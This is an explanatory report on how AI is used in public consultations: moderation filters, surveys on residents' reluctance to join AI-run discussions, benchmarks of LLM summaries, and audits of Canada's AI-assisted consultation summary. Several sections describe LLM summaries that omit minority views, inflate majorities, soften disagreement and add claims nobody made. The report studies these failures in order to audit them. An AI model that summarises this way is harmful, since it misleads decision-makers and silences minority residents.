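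More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and Hindi in Latin script. Better models widened the gap between the best- and worst-served languages, so an upgrade may not help all of a city's residents equally.

The study also found that counting only wrongly flagged comments can make the language a filter handles worst look like the one it handles best. A filter that understands no Tagalog might flag no Tagalog comments, so it would never flag an acceptable one but would also miss all the abuse. An organiser therefore needs to know, for each language, how often the filter flags acceptable comments and how often it misses abusive ones.

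Two of the three researchers work for a company, Tuteliq. Their broader argument, that software should judge what a message does instead of which words it uses, remains untested. The test sentences were deliberately difficult, so error rates would probably be lower for comments about a bus route. The researchers didn't test any commercial services, so their results don't show how well the strongest general-purpose LLMs of 2026 would do. Those models may be better at recognising context, but a city would still have to check this on comments from its own residents.

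### Appeals and published figures

Appeals can correct some of the remaining mistakes. For an appeal to work, the writer has to know that the post was removed and which rule it supposedly broke, and someone other than the original reviewer should read it in context. In their survey of the field, Behrendt and colleagues recommend telling users why a comment was deleted. LLMs can draft these explanations, but Behrendt and colleagues consider human moderators' decisions easier to understand. If a separate filter flagged the post, an LLM's explanation may also sound plausible without giving the filter's actual reason.

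If a consultation lasts four weeks and an appeal takes three, a hidden comment reappears after most people have stopped reading. An organiser could instead keep flagged comments visible until a person has checked them, except those containing threats or private information.

A city can't tell from appeals alone how often a filter is wrong, because many people never complain. Suppose software hid all 670 flagged comments, 490 of them wrongly, and one in ten of the wrongly flagged writers appealed. The city would receive 49 valid appeals and might conclude that it had made 49 mistakes, while the other 441 wrongly flagged comments stayed hidden. To estimate the number of mistakes, the city would also have to check a random sample of removed comments.

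Organisers differ in how much they disclose about removals. The UK health department published the number of vaping responses it had excluded, but Jigsaw's guide doesn't give a figure for Bowling Green. Polis users never hear about rejections, so they can't appeal against them.

A useful public record would list how many posts the software flagged, how many were removed by people, how many were restored after an appeal and which rules the posts broke, with separate figures for each language. As with the vaping responses, an independent reviewer could check a sample of the removed posts without the organiser having to republish the abuse.

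## Survey experiments on whether people will join discussions run by AI

Participants on adhocracy+ could barely tell how much AI was involved, so organisers have to tell people about it. Some residents may then decide not to join. Most experiments on AI facilitation can't detect this, because they recruit people first and then measure how the discussion goes. *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) studied the decision to join. People were less willing to join a discussion, and expected less of it, when they read that AI would do a moderator's work. The paper calls this an "AI penalty".

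### What the German respondents read

In February 2025, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,850 adults for the study, using quotas to match the German population by age, gender, region and education. Each respondent read short descriptions of six tasks, drawn at random from a list of 12. The survey randomly attributed three of the six to AI and three to humans. Respondents did not join a discussion or use an AI system.

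One description, for example, was about summarising contributions to give participants an overview, and its two versions differed only in whether they used the phrase "AI tools" or "human moderators". Other tasks included choosing a balanced group of participants, checking facts, flagging disruptive behaviour and translating.

After each description, respondents rated how interested they would be in taking part in such a session. They also rated five statements about its quality, such as "I trust this process".

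| Share above the midpoint of the scale | Human version | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Interested in taking part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expected good quality | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Average interest in discussions run by AI was 0.30 points lower on a seven-point scale, or about 0.15 standard deviations, and expected quality was about 0.22 standard deviations lower. Both effects are small, but with 11,100 ratings there is little doubt that they exist in the survey.

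Respondents were especially hesitant about AI summarising contributions, structuring arguments and aggregating opinions. They rated AI and humans about equally for fact-checking. These results surprised the researchers, who considered AI better suited to summarising than to checking facts.

The survey also asked people who had shown no interest in at least one AI version to explain why. Of these 761 people, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI and 13% preferred dealing with humans. (An OpenAI model sorted the answers.) At least 42% gave neither reason, and some of them may just dislike political discussions.

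### Which attitudes changed the effect

The penalty depended on what people thought of AI in particular. People who found technology in general stressful or distracting were no more put off by AI than anyone else.

The penalty on interest grew by 0.13 points for each extra point on a scale of perceived AI risks. It shrank by 0.07 points for each extra point on a scale of perceived benefits, and by 0.10 for each extra point on a scale of anthropomorphism, the tendency to think that AI could have human qualities such as humour or morals.

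The published averages and standard deviations suggest that someone one standard deviation more worried about AI than average would lose about 0.47 points of interest, while someone one standard deviation less worried would lose about 0.13. Someone one standard deviation more favourable than average on all three scales would gain an estimated 0.12 points.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn that this could create a new "deliberative divide", and they describe it as cutting across education and social background. That description is less certain than the warning, because they also write that they don't know how attitudes to AI are distributed across society. If older residents or those with less schooling distrust AI more, the new divide would deepen existing ones.

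### How turnout can rise while the group becomes less representative

AI can also make it easier to join, because a resident can take part at midnight, in her own language, without the city having to find a facilitator. So attendance may rise overall even if people who distrust AI stay away.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A city invites 10,000 residents, half of them comfortable with AI and half distrustful of it:

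| Format | Comfortable with AI | Distrustful of AI | Total | Distrustful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening meetings run by people | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Online discussion run by AI | 900 | 300 | 1,200 | 25% |

The city could truthfully announce that participation had risen by a fifth. But suppose the question is whether officials should use AI to check building plans, and 70% of the first group and 30% of the second are in favour. Support would be 50% at the meetings and 60% online, even though residents' views were the same in both cases. Washington's consultation on its own use of AI ran on an AI platform, so it was exposed to this problem. The risk would be much lower for a question about a bus stop, unless attitudes to buses and AI are correlated.

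The example exaggerates the shift to make it visible. For a shift that large, interest among distrustful people would have to fall by well over a third, but in the German survey the share of interested people fell by 16% overall.

A city could ask participants how they feel about AI and give more weight to the underrepresented group. It would need a separate survey to know the right proportions, and it would have to assume that the people who distrust AI but took part resemble those who stayed away. Offering some discussions led by a human would be a more direct solution, though it would give up part of the saving from using AI.

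### Results from the United States and the United Kingdom

In a related experiment a year later, the same two researchers did not find that AI made people less willing to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,800 people in each country for *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*. Respondents named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that took the opposite position and wanted to talk to them. The survey randomly varied whether they would talk to a human campaigner or a chatbot, and whether the aim was to inform or persuade them.

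| Effect of AI, in points on a seven-point scale | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Acceptability of the outreach | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Expected positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 |

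The confidence intervals for the first row rule out a loss of more than about 0.2 points in either country, which is smaller than the German loss of 0.30, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the first-row result.

The topic might explain the difference, because a talk with a campaigner is not a group discussion. The design might also explain it, because each German respondent read AI and human versions one after another, which draws attention to the contrast. Each American or British respondent read only one version, as would a resident who receives a real invitation. If the contrast produced much of the German penalty, the effect on real invitations would be smaller. Researchers could check by analysing only the first description each German respondent saw.

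If the results in the other rows also apply to consultations, a city that uses AI might fill its groups as easily as before but lose some of the public's trust.

AI may also attract people who avoid political conversations. In the UK, the more people avoided such conversations, the more favourably a chatbot affected their willingness to take part. Someone one standard deviation above average on avoidance would be about 0.2 points more willing to talk to the chatbot than to a human. The American result was in the same direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). This is plausible because a chatbot can't judge people socially, but the other participants in a group discussion still can.

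The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI, got more favourable results in a survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries. Asked how they would like community decisions handled, 49.7% chose to decide for themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, and 8.4% wanted another person to.

In the same survey, 77.2% said that a personalised AI report on what a community decision would mean for their household would make them more likely to join in. The survey did not test a report written by a council officer, so respondents may have been attracted by the report rather than the AI. They were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 67% were under 35, so they were probably more at ease with AI than most residents. They were also judging a personal assistant, which would not run the discussion.

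### From stated interest to attendance

People can say yes in a survey without committing to attend. In the German study, 47% expressed interest in the human-run sessions. Finland's Citizens' Parliament sent real invitations to 30,000 people, of whom about 8% volunteered and 2% took part. The countries and the questions differ, and the Finns had to give up a weekend, but clearly most people who say they are interested never attend.

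It's hard to know how this affects the penalty. Many of the Germans who fell below the midpoint because of AI must have been lukewarm to begin with and might have stayed at home anyway, in which case the survey overstates the loss. But a small doubt about AI might be enough to put off someone who is already unsure about childcare.

In the German results, income and education did not predict interest, although in France's Grand Débat the share of people with diplomas was one of the main predictors of where contributions came from. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that time and money may matter only when people have to act on their interest.

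Attitudes can also affect who drops out during recruitment. *Who will not deliberate?* (Karjalainen and Rapeli, 2015) examines recruitment for a 2012 Finnish deliberation that ended with 207 participants. Age and life situation were the main predictors of dropping out, but a negative opinion of immigration and a reluctance to face conflicting views also played an important role. Distrust of AI could plausibly lead people to drop out too.

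A city could settle much of this cheaply the next time it sends out invitations. It would announce an AI facilitator in a random half of the letters and a human one in the rest, then count who signed up and who came. It would have to run both formats to avoid deceiving residents. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also call for a test with actual invitations. Until someone runs one, the 7.4-point drop is better read as evidence of reluctance than as a forecast of attendance.

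A survey comparing AI-run discussions with web forms would also be useful. The German survey compared AI with human moderators, but a city with 10,000 participants may not be able to afford human moderators, so its realistic alternative to AI is a web form. A resident who would prefer a human moderator to an AI might still prefer an AI-run discussion to a form.

### Whether people mind less after using one

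*AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, a project that lists Mirta Galesic and Joshua Becker as collaborators, tests whether people accept an AI as a legitimate facilitator. In its first experiment, participants read heated online arguments written by an LLM, each followed by a facilitator's message labeled "AI" or "human". The wording of the message was the same under both labels.

Participants rated the facilitator lower on both warmth and competence when it was labeled "AI", although the researchers had expected people to see AI as cold but capable. Participants preferred messages that acknowledged feelings or helped each side see the other's perspective, and they least liked messages about what other people do or what the community expects.

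People who had read a message from the AI facilitator to two fictional strangers were substantially less averse to it than people who had not. This suggests that familiarity reduces aversion, although reading such a message is very mild exposure. A second experiment, still under way, puts pairs of people who disagree into a live conversation with an AI facilitator.

General experience with AI seems to reduce people's reluctance to join AI-run discussions only slightly. In the German survey, each extra point on a scale of AI use was associated with a 0.03-point smaller penalty on interest, and there was no significant association with expected quality. Experience may not explain even this small difference in interest, because people who like AI are more likely to use it.

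Evidence from real discussions is more encouraging. People who divided money between charities preferred having an LLM facilitator once they had tried one. Vuk and colleagues found that labelling their argument bot as AI did not significantly change how many arguments people raised. When the bot acted as moderator, it lowered ratings of representativeness by almost the same amount with or without the label, so participants seem to have objected to what the bot did rather than to the label.

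However, all these participants had already agreed to join a study. If aversion does fade with use, the most averse people are the least likely to try an AI facilitator and discover this. An organiser could include a two-minute demonstration in the invitation so that residents could at least judge the facilitator before deciding whether to join.

### What professional facilitators would hand over

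Facilitators can also keep AI out of a discussion, since they often choose the tools. In early 2025, researchers at Jigsaw interviewed 22 facilitators on six continents, including specialists in citizens' assemblies and peacebuilding. Beacock and Saltz (2025) report the results in *Facilitation in the AI Era*, which some of the facilitators co-authored.

Jigsaw develops Sensemaker, so it has an interest in the answers. Its researchers showed the facilitators ten product ideas, and all five opportunities in the report are for new technology. Two of them, live analysis of a conversation and interactive public reports, are close to what Sensemaker does. Jigsaw says it isn't necessarily planning to build the designs. The facilitators also have an interest, because software that assists them is better for their careers than software that replaces them.

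Many of the interviewees would gladly let AI sort thousands of submissions, as in a participatory budget, where residents propose how to spend public money. They also wanted its help with translation, outreach and turning dense briefing papers into audio or video. Some already used ChatGPT to summarise participants' questions during a meeting.

They cautioned that showing a live summary to the group could bias people's reactions or reinforce tensions, and said participants should be able to challenge its content.

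The facilitators did not want to hand over a group's work of listening, thinking and compromising to AI. Saving time on this work is often no advantage, since the shared effort helps people accept the result. Some facilitators deliberately stop a group from deciding too soon. Groups also often reach agreement by letting go of earlier complaints, so an AI that can retrieve every complaint might prolong the dispute.

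Beacock and Saltz mostly write "many" or "most" without giving numbers, and 22 people are too few to represent a profession. Their account is more useful for the reasons it gives than as a measure of opinion.

Some facilitators expected participants to accept AI most easily for sorting large amounts of input, because the need would be obvious, but the German respondents were especially wary of AI for this task. Both could be right, since the survey's descriptions never mentioned how many contributions there were. The facilitators had noticed that people are less receptive when nobody explains which problem the AI is meant to solve. Repeating the survey with a sentence such as "The city has received 30,000 comments" would test whether giving a reason reduces the penalty.

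Bjørn Bedsted, a Danish specialist in citizen participation, is more worried about summaries than Jigsaw's interviewees were. In the European Science-Media Hub's *Can digital tools revive European democracy?* (2026), he welcomes AI translation and help with large amounts of information. But he argues that an organiser who lets AI turn people's contributions into a final result, and announces it as what citizens think, is "taking agency away from citizens". Respondents to the Collective Intelligence Project survey made a similar distinction. 38% would use AI to find common ground whenever it might be useful, but only 13.5% would make that common ground the basis for new rules.

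## Whether AI summaries represent everyone: the DeliberationBank test

When an organiser presents an AI summary as what citizens think, they are relying on its accuracy. Readers can't judge that from the summary alone, because an LLM's prose is just as smooth when its content is wrong. Checking it requires comparing the summary with the original comments.

### Four ways a fluent summary can fail

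Suppose ten residents comment on the plan to close the bus stop outside the care home:

1. "Keep it. My mother lives there."
2. "Keep it. Half the passengers use walking frames."
3. "Keep it. The next stop is up a hill."
4. "Keep it. The night staff need it."
5. "Keep it."
6. "Please don't close it."
7. "Close it. Hardly anyone gets on there."
8. "Close it and spend the money on evening buses."
9. "Close it. The bus blocks the road."
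10. "Move it fifty metres. Drivers can't see people stepping out from behind the bus."

An LLM might write: "Residents overwhelmingly want to keep the stop. Some raised questions about cost and traffic. Most would accept a less frequent service." This reads well, but it contains four errors:

| Error | Summary | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Omits a minority view | Nothing about crossing the road | One person describes a danger to pedestrians |
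| Inflates a common view | "Overwhelmingly" | Six of the ten want to keep the stop where it is |
| Softens a disagreement | "Some raised questions" | Three people want to close the stop |
| Adds something nobody wrote | "Most would accept a less frequent service" | Nobody mentions how often the bus runs |

Readers can catch the invented sentence most easily, by looking for a comment that supports it and finding none. The omission is the hardest error to catch because the summary has no sentence to check, and it may also be the most serious one here, since the missing comment is about someone getting hit by a car.

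### How DeliberationBank works

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions, summaries and ratings that researchers released in October 2025 to test how well LLMs summarise public input. Five of its ten questions ask people to take a side, for instance on whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone. The other five are open-ended, such as how people would change the tipping system. For each question, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion, for a total of 3,000 opinions.

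Five LLMs then produced 750 summaries from batches of these opinions. Another 4,500 people judged the summaries. Each wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated one summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- Representativeness: how far it reflected their own perspective
- Informativeness: how much useful information it gave
- Neutrality: whether it was balanced
- Policy approval: whether they would want policymakers to use it

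Having people rate the summaries is better than having another LLM do it, as is common in this field. But the raters had not written any of the opinions being summarised. Suppose a rater opposes tipping because it lets restaurants underpay their staff, and nobody in the batch made that point. An accurate summary would leave it out and still get a low rating for representativeness. Some batches had only ten opinions, so this probably happened often. The ratings depend on which opinions were in the batch as well as on how well the LLM summarised them.

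### A model trained to predict people's ratings

The researchers trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to score many more summaries than people could read. Given a question, one person's opinion and a summary, it predicts the four ratings that person would give. The researchers used 3,600 of the human judgments to train it and the other 900 to test it.

Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.47 for representativeness, 0.44 for informativeness, 0.49 for neutrality and 0.38 for policy approval, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ranking. The next best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without special training, averaged about 0.20.

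A correlation of 0.47 is still moderate, since it accounts for only about 22% of the variation in how people ranked the summaries. Some of the rest may come from inconsistency among those people. Only one person made each judgment, so the figures don't show how closely two people with the same opinion would have agreed.

The trained judge also performed much worse on new subjects. On two questions outside the original ten, about phones in schools and flexible working, the correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.23. A city couldn't rely on the judge to check a summary about bus stops without first collecting ratings from its own residents.

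### Which models did best

The researchers used DeliberationJudge to compare 18 LLMs on the original ten questions. GPT-5-Mini came first, averaging 0.622 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by GPT-5 (0.617), Claude Sonnet 4 (0.615) and Claude Opus 4 (0.614). The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, came last with 0.550.

The best model scored about 4.0 and the worst about 3.4 when their scores are converted back to the five-point scale. The top four were within 0.1 points of each other, so an organiser could reasonably have chosen between them on price. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a model at the end of 2026.

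Scores rose as the number of opinions in a batch grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. The researchers conclude that LLMs make poor use of larger sets. Scores may instead have levelled off because the first hundred opinions already contain most of the common arguments, leaving little for a short summary to add.

### How minority opinions fared

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI has changed people's lives. They defined a minority in two ways, first by asking people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and second by using software to find opinions that were unusual in content. They later used the software on all ten original questions.

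| Minority group | Question | Shortfall in representativeness (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought they were in a minority | Tariffs | Up to 0.08 |
| People who thought they were in a minority | AI | About 0.02 |
| Unusual opinions | Tariffs | 0.03 |
| Unusual opinions | AI | 0.04 |
| Unusual opinions | All ten | 0.036 |
| Randomly chosen opinions, for comparison | All ten | 0.001 |

The largest shortfall is equivalent to about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, as large as the overall difference between the best and worst models. The average shortfall for unusual opinions is about 0.3 points. It was similar for all 18 models, ranging from 0.031 to 0.040, so switching models would not have solved the problem.

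This is good evidence of a consistent pattern, but the scores came from DeliberationJudge. If it tends to score unusual opinions low regardless of the summary, some of the shortfall comes from the judge. The researchers could check this by comparing the ratings from people with common and uncommon opinions among the 4,500.

A summary should sometimes leave out an unusual opinion. One person's comment that AI helped them ferment kombucha, for example, is of little use to most policymakers. The warning about pedestrians at the bus stop could matter to them, but it would be just as unusual, and the score can't distinguish between the two.

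The instructions may also have contributed to the gap. The researchers asked each LLM for "an overall summary of the comments" and didn't tell it to include minority views. A prompt that did so might have narrowed the gap.

### Newer models and different themes

*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium on sorting comments, a step that often comes before summarising them. The 1,260 comments were about a US rule on the foods that shops must stock if they accept food-assistance benefits.

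All four models were good at identifying whether a comment supported or opposed the rule, matching human labels for 93% to 96% of a sample of 150 comments. But their themes differed widely. GPT-5.4 produced an average of 237 themes and Mistral Medium 137, and the models' lists had almost no labels in common. Some of the mismatch in labels is only wording, since "store costs" and "retailer burden" would count as different themes.

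When the models had to choose from an expert's list of 17 categories, the deepest disagreements disappeared. Najera and colleagues argue that the list hid these disagreements without resolving them, because a comment that makes several arguments still gets only one label. Consult's reviewers had a related problem when they shortened the list of themes too much. An official who knows only that a model is 95% accurate at identifying support and opposition therefore knows little about which arguments it will emphasize.

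### An official summary in Canada

The Canadian government's published summary of the consultation on its national AI strategy can be checked. The ministry used several LLMs to sort the responses and took some of the report's text directly from their output. The ministry said human reviewers had ensured "comprehensive representation of all perspectives", according to BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*.

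Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, compared 5,253 responses on two topics with the official six-sentence summary of each topic. He measured how close each response was in meaning to the nearest sentence in the summary, and counted a response as excluded if its similarity score was more than one standard deviation below the average.

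By this measure, the summaries excluded 17% of responses about education and 15% of those about trust. These totals mean little, because about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution falls below the measure's cutoff. The differences between groups are more informative. The measure classed as excluded 79% of responses in a group critical of educational technology and 88% in a group that distrusted oversight of AI, but almost none in the groups most supportive of AI.

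"Excluded" is too strong for the second group, since the official summary on trust does mention strong scepticism. Mahajan also accepts that his measure can't always distinguish an omission from a fair generalisation. For example, a summary might turn "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement", which keeps the subject but loses the force of the objection.

The paper first reported that the official summaries covered the responses less well than a random selection of responses would. A revised abstract, which The Living Library published under the same title, reverses this result. The official summaries had higher average coverage than random text of exactly the same length, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant. Critics still had the lowest coverage. Extracts chosen from the responses covered people's views better than the official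 summaries without being longer, so lack of space doesn't fully explain the gap.

Michael Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, found a similar problem in the government's summary of 32 expert reports. He had ChatGPT and Perplexity summarise the same reports and concluded that the official version had softened direct advice into an "illusion of consensus". His comparison isn't a controlled test, but if other AI tools kept the disagreements, the softening may have come from the government's instructions or editing rather than from AI in general.

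### Five standards and how to check them

In *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, August 2026), Beth Simone Noveck of the GovLab argues that AI-assisted listening should meet five standards: fidelity, preserved disagreement, traceability, contestability and a clear link to decisions. An organiser can turn each standard into a practical check.

**Fidelity** means that the report reflects what people said. To check it, someone outside the project who hasn't read the report could draw 100 comments at random, write down the main point of each, and then look for those points in the report. If 12 are missing, the report probably omits the main point of between 7% and 20% of all comments.

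A random sample, like a partial check of Consult's labels, will usually miss a point that only one person makes. Najera and colleagues suggest having people review the comments on which several models disagree. This would help with complicated comments but might miss a simple warning.

The organiser could also add a few test comments that raise rare but serious points to a copy of the data, then check whether the summary includes those points. People should write these comments, because LLMs imitate the public badly. In *DOCKET* (2026), five LLMs, including GPT and Llama models, wrote comments on proposed US regulations. Even when asked to write as a labor union, they relied on the same procedural and economic arguments, and they agreed most with government and industry.

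To preserve disagreement, the report should give the number of people who disagreed with each main conclusion and their strongest reason, rather than only mentioning "mixed views". The organiser can then show the passage to a few of those people and ask whether they recognise their position in it.

Another option is to publish a small selection of real comments. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) discusses a rule under which each selected comment stands for about the same number of participants. With 600 participants and ten comments, each would stand for about 60 people. That would ensure a minority of 120 was represented, but finding one person's warning about pedestrians would still require a separate search.

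A check of **traceability** goes in the opposite direction, from the report back to the comments. A checker could choose twenty sentences from the report and open the comments cited for each. This would expose the invented claim about a less frequent bus service, and counting the comments would show that "overwhelmingly" was unjustified. Sensemaker's citations make this check possible for part of its report.

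**Contestability** means that participants can challenge how the report represents their views. They need to see the draft while staff can still change it. Publishing the number of corrections participants requested and the number staff accepted would show whether they had a real chance to change the report.

**A clear link to decisions** can be a public table listing each main point, the authority's decision, the reason for it and the date. A checker could pick five rows, ask for the document in which officials made each decision, and confirm that none of these documents predates the consultation.

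### Correcting the analysis in the room

Dembrane, a Dutch start-up, makes software that transcribes conversations small groups record on phones and identifies themes in them. According to Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), participants can check and challenge the analysis before they go home. Speakers know what they meant, so they can spot mistakes that an outside reader would miss.

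The peacebuilding charity Co-operation Ireland used the tool in Derry/Londonderry, Northern Ireland, in April 2025. Over three days, 30 residents discussed how to make the city safer and more inclusive. Co-operation Ireland's *Voice Matters Deliberative Panel Report and Recommendations* (2025) records that 10,500 invitations drew 134 applicants, and that the organisers chose the panel from them by lottery to match the population as closely as possible. Participants could opt out of data collection.

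After each day, facilitators presented the findings and participants received printed summaries, according to People Powered's *Voice Matters*. This let facilitators find and correct what the AI had missed, misinterpreted or transcribed wrongly before they finalised the day's summary. Participants could join a working group to help with the final report. They also voted on the recommendations by putting stickers on the proposals they preferred, so the AI did not choose the priorities.

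The software deliberately doesn't identify speakers. Recordings can be dangerous in a city where people are discussing paramilitaries, and the organisers thought this feature made participants feel safer. But it also means that a checker who confirms that a point came up five times can't tell whether five people made it or one person repeated it.

The final report describes a major debate about flags and murals, in which some people felt safer without them and others felt that removing them erased their identity. But the list of top recommendations includes new housing with "no divisive symbols or flags" and omits the objection. The notes from one table describe a "universal desire" to remove such emblems from housing, which may be accurate for that table. An official who read only the recommendations and those notes wouldn't know that the panel had disagreed.

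### Whether correction works

The evidence from Derry is mostly testimony from the organiser and the company. Ireland Twiggs, who coordinated the project, told People Powered that people took part more than in previous years, and facilitators noticed more openness. But the topic had changed since earlier panels, and the organisers had added a skills workshop, so the software may not be the reason. Neither account gives the number of corrections participants made or errors that remained.

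The closest experimental evidence comes from the Habermas Machine study, in which participants preferred statements that took their criticisms into account. This supports asking people to comment on a draft, but the study measured which statements participants liked, not whether they were accurate.

Twiggs also calls the technology a "neutral third voice", but a Ukrainian team's experience gives reason to doubt this. In Bridge's *An AI assistant for group discussions* (2026), the team reports that its own prompts made Dembrane favour majority opinions and lose minority ones, and recommends a separate instruction to protect minority views. If the organiser's wording can change whose opinions appear, participants should be able to see the prompts as well as the summary.

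Corrections made in the room can't help people who are absent. No one selected in Derry was aged 16 to 21, although the target was 9.5% and the working group's joint statement puts young people first in its list of needs. Consultation Guru also argues that more accurate analysis doesn't make an unrepresentative group representative.

People Powered reports that the local council came to support the project and let the organisers present to it, but doesn't name any policy the council adopted as a result.

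An organiser could test the correction step at the next event by letting a random half of the tables correct their summaries. Independent readers who don't know which tables made corrections would then compare each summary with its transcript and count the four kinds of error.
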